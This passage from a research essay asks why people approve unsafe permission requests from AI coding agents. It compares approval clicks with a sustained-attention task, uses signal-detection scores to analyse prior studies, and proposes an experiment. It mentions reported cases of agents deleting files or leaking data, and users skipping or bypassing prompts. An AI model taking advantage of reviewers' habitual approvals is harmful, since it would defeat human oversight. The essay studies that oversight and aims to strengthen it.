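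This looks a little like habit in the strict sense, because people approved outcomes they had recently said they didn't want. But nobody had repeated these approvals for long, and people may have changed their minds. Someone who says an agent should never read bank transactions might find it harder to refuse when the agent offers to use them to work out a travel budget.

### What people say about their own clicking

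Practitioners' accounts can help show what people think they're doing when they approve, which the counts don't measure. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests.

Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think this figure is probably too low, because people may not notice or admit a decline. In Anthropic's test, 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous command. The gap between that and the 47.7% who said they read carefully suggests that people overestimate their own care, but the comparison is loose because the two groups did different work.

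In some of the interviews, practitioners described something close to an automatic click. One clicked through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. This practitioner sometimes bypassed the prompts. Wang and colleagues write in their position paper that a single task can trigger dozens of prompts and turn users into "OK-button machines".

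But many practitioners also said they adjust how carefully they read. In the survey, 76.6% check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Some of those interviewed pay less attention when the agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. This is a reasonable way to save effort, and it differs from failing to notice a request. However, it works only if people can tell from a quick glance which requests need a closer look. A person who checks carefully only when something seems unusual will miss a dangerous command that looks routine.

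Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including confirmed harm and weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited. They judged that the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request, for example because it showed a short command to run a script but not what the script did. A few reports involved both.

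Zhong and colleagues have no separate category for people who saw an informative prompt and approved it by reflex. Such clicks are not necessarily rare, because people may be more willing to report that an agent deleted their files than that they had just given it permission, and they may not remember the click. But in most of the reports where user review played a part, the user did not click to approve the action because they had already decided, perhaps days earlier and after answering hundreds of harmless requests, that the agent no longer needed to ask.

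## How closely the task models an approval click

No published study appears to have tested the same people on both the SART and a run of approval prompts, so it is unknown whether people who often press for the 3 also approve requests they should refuse. For now, any comparison has to rest on the features the two tasks share and on separate findings on each.

### Where the two look alike

In both tasks, one response is right nearly every time and people have some reason to hurry. An agent that asks for approval stops work until the person answers. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated check complete about 25% more pull requests (batches of code changes ready for review). Users who switched may have been more productive anyway, but waiting for approvals probably slows people down. Refusals also became rarer as sessions went on in Anthropic's test.

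Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, used pop-up dialogs in a task much like the SART. They asked 1,236 online workers to answer as many dialogs as they could before a timer ran out, clicking "Yes" if the University of Bonn had signed the message and "No" if the signer was unknown. The workers knew this rule in advance, as in the SART, and could tell the right answer from one line of text. Messages from an unknown signer made up about half of the dialogs for some workers, a quarter for others and one in twenty for the rest.

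People who rarely saw messages from unknown signers wrongly accepted about 16 percentage points more of them than people who saw them half the time (95% confidence interval 9 to 23). This matches the effect of rarity in the SART, but the first group saw only three such messages, the earliest after 20 safe messages in a row. The other group saw about 20, so they had more chances to learn from a mistake.

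Busse and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment in which people clicked "Yes" repeatedly until the text told them to click "No". People took a median of 9.3 seconds on the first dialog, 3.0 on the third and 2.0 on the twentieth. When the text changed after a single dialog, 72% still clicked "Yes", compared with 85% (80 of 94) after twenty dialogs, so most of the errors didn't need much repetition. "No" had also been disabled until the text changed, which gave people little reason to expect that button to matter.

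### Where they differ

| Feature | SART | Approval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of go events | 89% in the standard version | Probably over 90% in everyday coding, but 50% and 61% in two experiments |
| Pace | A new digit every 1.15 seconds, with presses after about a third of a second | Set by the person, from about 2 seconds for a practised dialog to 39 for a detailed request |
| Telling the cases apart | Easy, with d′ above 4 under the reversed rule | Sometimes obvious, sometimes impossible from the prompt alone |
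| Cost of delay | None, because the next digit comes at the same time anyway | The agent waits, and so may the person |
| Feedback after a mistake | Usually none on screen, but people nearly always notice | Often none until the damage appears |
| Way of withholding | Do nothing for about a second | Choose "refuse", or leave the agent waiting |
| Other work | None | The prompt often interrupts it |

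The difference in pace makes it hard to explain most unsafe approvals as failures to stop. By the earlier estimate, a person needs about 360 milliseconds to identify a digit and stop the press. Someone who takes eight seconds over a request has plenty of time to stop, even if reading it takes several seconds. A failure to stop is more plausible when a person has a finger on the Enter key and expects another harmless request. It could also happen at the end of a longer decision, if the person notices something wrong just as they click.

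An approval prompt also stays on the screen until someone answers it, whereas in the SART a person whose mind has wandered can go on tapping in rhythm. A person who drifts off completely will probably stop answering prompts, which wastes time but doesn't approve anything. A lapse causes an unsafe approval only if the person is too distracted to read but can still find the button and click it. People do many routine things in that state, but a lapse is still less likely to cause an unsafe approval than to cause a commission error in the SART.

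Refusing a request takes a different movement from approving it, as in the two-button version of the SART. People made far fewer errors in that version when they needed both buttons equally often. If someone almost never needs "refuse", their hand may still be ready to approve. But they can avoid harm without completing the refusal, as long as they stop before pressing "approve".

The SART also differs from an approval click in the feedback people get. Bedi and colleagues displayed feedback only during 45 practice trials, but people in the SART generally know when they have pressed for a 3. Someone who approves a command that copies a password to a public website may not learn of the mistake for weeks. In Peebles and Bothell's two-strategy model, clicking without checking becomes less attractive after an error, but an error the person never discovers counts as a success and makes careless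 clicking more attractive. People may also fail to sense that they have less control. In Yan's experiment, those who set rules in advance let through more overreaching actions than those who approved every action, but they reported feeling about as much in control.

SART participants also have only one task. In a 2016 study by Brigham Young University and Google Chrome engineers, up to 90% of people disregarded security messages that interrupted them while they were typing, watching a video or uploading files, according to Security Magazine's *People Disregard Security Warnings Because of Bad Timing* (2016). The researchers attributed this to interference between two tasks. A programmer who clicks "approve" without reading may be concentrating hard on the code, so neither "on task" nor "mind-wandering" describes them well.

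### Sensitivity and criterion for approvals

We can score approvals the same way as the SART, with approval as the go response. For the conventional prompt tested by Hossain and colleagues, the z-values for safe and unsafe requests are 1.383 and 0.126, which gives a d′ of about 1.26 and a c of −0.75. The table gives the scores for all four prompts and for the people in Yan's experiment who had to approve every action.

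| Prompt | Safe approved | Unsafe approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| With exact details | 90.0% | 43.3% | 1.45 | −0.56 |
| With instructions and full log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Same facts organised by consequence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 1.77 | −0.19 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 1.81 | −0.66 |

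All five d′ values are well below the 2.70 that Bedi and colleagues found for the standard SART. This doesn't show that reviewers pay less attention than people watching digits, because the conventional prompt didn't contain enough information to identify two-thirds of the unsafe requests. Suppose a reviewer approved those requests as often as safe ones, but separated the other third from safe requests with a d′ of 2.7. They would approve about 9% of the identifiable unsafe requests and 64% of unsafe requests overall. Their overall d′ would be only about 1.0, lower than the 1.26 that real people achieved.

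Missing information explains only part of the gap. Even when the danger was visible in the action itself, people with the full log had a d′ of about 1.8, well below the SART's. That estimate is rough because it is based on only 40 decisions.

Pooling different people's answers also lowers d′. Bedi and colleagues calculated a score for each person and averaged the scores, while the approval figures come from adding everyone's decisions together. If everyone has the same sensitivity but their criteria are normally distributed with a standard deviation of s, then

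$$d'_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{d'_{\text{individual}}}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

With an individual d′ of 2.7 and an s of 0.5, the pooled value is 2.4. An s of 1 lowers it to 1.9. Pooling alone would lower it to 1.26 only if s were about 1.9. Roughly a sixth of people would then approve at least 98% of unsafe requests, and another sixth would approve 5% or less. Reviewers may differ a good deal, but probably not that much.

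An average d′ also hides differences between requests. In Yan's experiment, the d′ for telling a single overreaching action from the required ones ranges from about 0.4 for phoning the airport to 2.4 for posting publicly about the trip. The low figure probably reflects disagreement about whether the call was unwelcome. An average of the two is a poor guide to how well people would recognise a dangerous command.

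A strong bias towards pressing keeps total errors low in the SART, but half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, so a criterion (c) of zero minimises errors there. With the same d′ and a c of zero, people who saw the conventional prompt would have made about 64 mistakes instead of 76. They may have leaned towards approving because they expected most requests to be harmless, as they are in everyday use, or because they were reluctant to refuse without a visible reason. The second explanation fits the shift in c towards zero as the prompts gave more information.

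Anthropic's test is closer to everyday use because the dangerous command was rare, but Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless prompts the testers approved. If they approved 97%, like ordinary users, d′ would be about 0.8 and c about −1.5. That bias would be much stronger than in either experiment in the table, as we would expect when danger is rare. But the calculation combines data from two groups of people, and it can't distinguish testers who didn't read the command from those who read it and thought it didn't matter.

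### What should help if people can't stop in time

If unsafe approvals are failures to stop a click, disabling the "approve" button for about a second should prevent many of them and raise d′.

The 2013 experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues allow a partial test. One of their software installation dialogs had an animated highlight that started when a person moved the mouse over the install button. The highlight spread towards the publisher's name, which was either genuine or a suspicious misspelling. In another version, people also couldn't click until five seconds after the animation began. Both designs drew attention to the name when people were already close to clicking.

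With the animation alone, people installed the genuine software 70% of the time and the suspicious software 43% of the time. Adding the delay lowered these rates to 60% and 31%. Calculated from these rates, d′ hardly changed (from 0.70 to 0.73), while c rose from −0.16 to 0.12. This resembles Bedi and colleagues' result with the SART, where a delay changed the criterion but had no detectable effect on sensitivity. The small change in d′ is weak evidence against the stopping account, because with about 90 people in each condition the true change could have been up to half a point in either direction.

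In another of the 2013 experiments, the dialog asked for permission to use files on the computer. Increasing the delay from five to ten seconds reduced approvals of the suspicious request from 27% to 19%, but it also reduced approvals of the harmless one from 36% to 24%. Because approvals of both fell, the result doesn't show that people were trying to stop a habitual click. Some may have grown tired of waiting.

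Delay looked more useful after people had answered the same dialog many times. The first time the text changed, 14% responded correctly with an ordinary dialog, compared with 59% when the dialog had an animated highlight and a delay. This is more than the two- to threefold improvement reported in the researchers' summary. A static yellow-on-black highlight barely helped, with 15% responding correctly. Because the researchers didn't test the delay without the animation, we can't tell whether people needed more time or movement to draw their attention.

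### When reading a prompt is worth the time

If people approve without reading to save time, they should read more when mistakes have worse consequences for them and when they find out about their mistakes. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that their scrutiny depends on time pressure, the importance of the task, its consequences and their trust in the agent. People choosing where to spend their time would behave this way, though the practitioners may not always follow the rule they describe.

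Suppose a person spends 5 seconds reading each of 500 prompts, one of which is dangerous. Reading raises their chance of catching it by half, say from 20% to 70%. They spend 2,500 seconds, or nearly 42 minutes, to gain that extra chance. If n is the number of prompts, t the reading time for each and Δ the increase in the chance of catching the danger, reading pays only if approving the dangerous request would cost more than

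$$\frac{nt}{\Delta} = \frac{500 \times 5}{0.5} = 5{,}000 \text{ seconds,}$$

or about 83 minutes. Someone who could restore a deleted folder from a backup in ten minutes would save time by not reading. Someone who might lose a company's customer records should read every prompt. The threshold falls to about 8 minutes if one request in 50 is dangerous and rises to nearly 14 hours if only one in 5,000 is.

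A person could also read only the requests to delete, send or change something important. Suppose there are 50 of these, and they include the dangerous one four times out of five. Reading now takes 250 seconds and raises the chance of catching the danger by 40 percentage points, so it saves time on average if a mistake would waste more than about 10 minutes. Most of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they check such requests more closely, but this strategy fails if the dangerous request looks routine.

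These calculations assume that people can estimate the danger and the harm it would cause. In practice, people mostly learn that they find nothing wrong when they read. The harm may also fall on an employer or customers, who would want the person to read in cases where it isn't worth that person's own time.

Busse and colleagues tested the effect of stakes. Some workers earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each message they correctly accepted, up to 50 cents, and believed they would lose everything they had earned if they accepted one from an unknown signer. Their rate of wrongly accepting these messages was 12 to 14 percentage points lower than that of workers who had no bonus to lose. Most workers who had a bonus and rarely saw such messages never accepted one.

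This supports the idea that people can choose to be more careful. But the bonus total on the screen dropped to zero after a mistake, so the experiment combined higher stakes with immediate feedback. The money may also have kept people's attention from wandering. The larger payment made little difference, perhaps because both groups could lose at most 50 cents.

### Re-engaging attention and supplying information

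If lapses of attention cause the errors, anything that brings attention back to the request should help, even if the stakes stay the same. One of Busse and colleagues' designs kept the "Yes" button disabled until people had moved the cursor across the important text. This made little difference when exceptions were common, but when they were rare it removed nearly all of the 16-point increase in errors. We would expect this if repetition had stopped people from looking at the text. But the extra movement also slowed people down, as a longer mouse movement does in the SART, so it could also have helped those who were about to click too soon.

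The warnings that kept changing their appearance come closer to testing attention, because they don't force anyone to wait. People kept heeding those warnings for longer, but they may have started reading again because the message looked new rather than because their minds had been elsewhere. To test the lapse view properly, researchers would need to know what people were attending to just before they clicked.

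If the problem is missing information, none of these changes is enough. A person who waits, concentrates and cares about the outcome still can't tell that an attachment contains forbidden data if the prompt shows only its file name. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly with the conventional prompt and 77% with the full log. They also rated the log as more demanding, at 44 on a workload scale compared with 27 for the conventional prompt. People might stop reading such a detailed prompt on a busy day, so adding the missing information could make habitual clicking worse.

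### An experiment to separate the explanations

In a direct test, software developers could supervise an agent working on a copy of a real project. Each developer would answer 400 prompts. Dangerous requests would appear at random and make up 5% of the prompts for some developers and 50% for others. As in Anthropic's test, the researchers would change only the displayed text.

Half the people would have to wait one second before the "approve" button worked. One second is enough to stop a click but too short to read most requests, since an adult reads about four words a second. A longer delay would make the results harder to interpret. Someone who has to wait five seconds anyway can read the request without losing more time, so they might become more careful even if their errors had come from a preference for speed.

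The researchers would also vary how easy the danger was to see. In some dangerous prompts, the agent would ask outright to delete the customer database. In others, it would ask to run an ordinary-looking script, and only someone who opened the script would discover that it deleted the database. Safe requests would need the same range of wording and length, so that people couldn't recognise danger from the format alone.

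| Main cause of unsafe approvals | When danger is rare | One-second delay | Plain or hidden danger | Typical unsafe approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to stop | More errors | Plain dangers caught more often and d′ rises | Delay helps little with hidden dangers | Very fast, and noticed at once |
| Choosing speed | More errors | Little change | Errors with both, more with hidden dangers | Fast, and the person can't recall the request |
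| Lapse of attention | More errors, especially after long safe runs | Helps only if waiting brings attention back | Errors with both | Uneven timing, with thoughts elsewhere |
| Missing information | Little change | Little change | Nearly all errors involve hidden dangers | Slow, and the person recalls the prompt correctly |

Response times would show whether people clicked before they could have read the request. The program should also record clicks on the button while it is disabled. If people often clicked then and went on to refuse the request, that would be good evidence that they had started to approve it before they recognised the danger.

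The researchers would show thought probes after randomly chosen prompts, including safe ones, so that people couldn't take a probe as a sign of a mistake. The answers should distinguish thoughts about the request, the programming work and something unrelated. In some probes, the researchers would instead ask what the person had just approved. Frequent probes might make people read more carefully, so the study would need a comparison group without them.

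Deliberately clicking fast and lapses of attention could still be hard to tell apart, because both can produce quick clicks on requests that people don't remember. The researchers could therefore pay half of the participants a bonus and deduct part of it at the end for each unsafe approval. Hiding the total until then would separate the effect of stakes from that of feedback. If the bonus sharply reduced errors but didn't change reports of unrelated thoughts, the errors would more likely be due to a choice of speed than to lapses.

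Combining rarity, delay and bonus would require eight groups. At a 5% danger rate, each person would see 20 dangerous requests, perhaps 10 plain and 10 hidden. If people's approval rates for the plain ones had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the researchers would need about 44 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 25%. That comes to about 350 people, not counting the group without probes.

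The same people should also do the standard SART on another day. With 350 participants, researchers could reliably detect a correlation as small as 0.15 between commission errors and unsafe approvals. They should analyze plain and hidden dangers separately, because pressing for a clearly visible 3 has little in common with approving a script whose contents the person never saw. They would also need to control for each person's speed, since someone who rushes through everything would probably do badly on both tasks.
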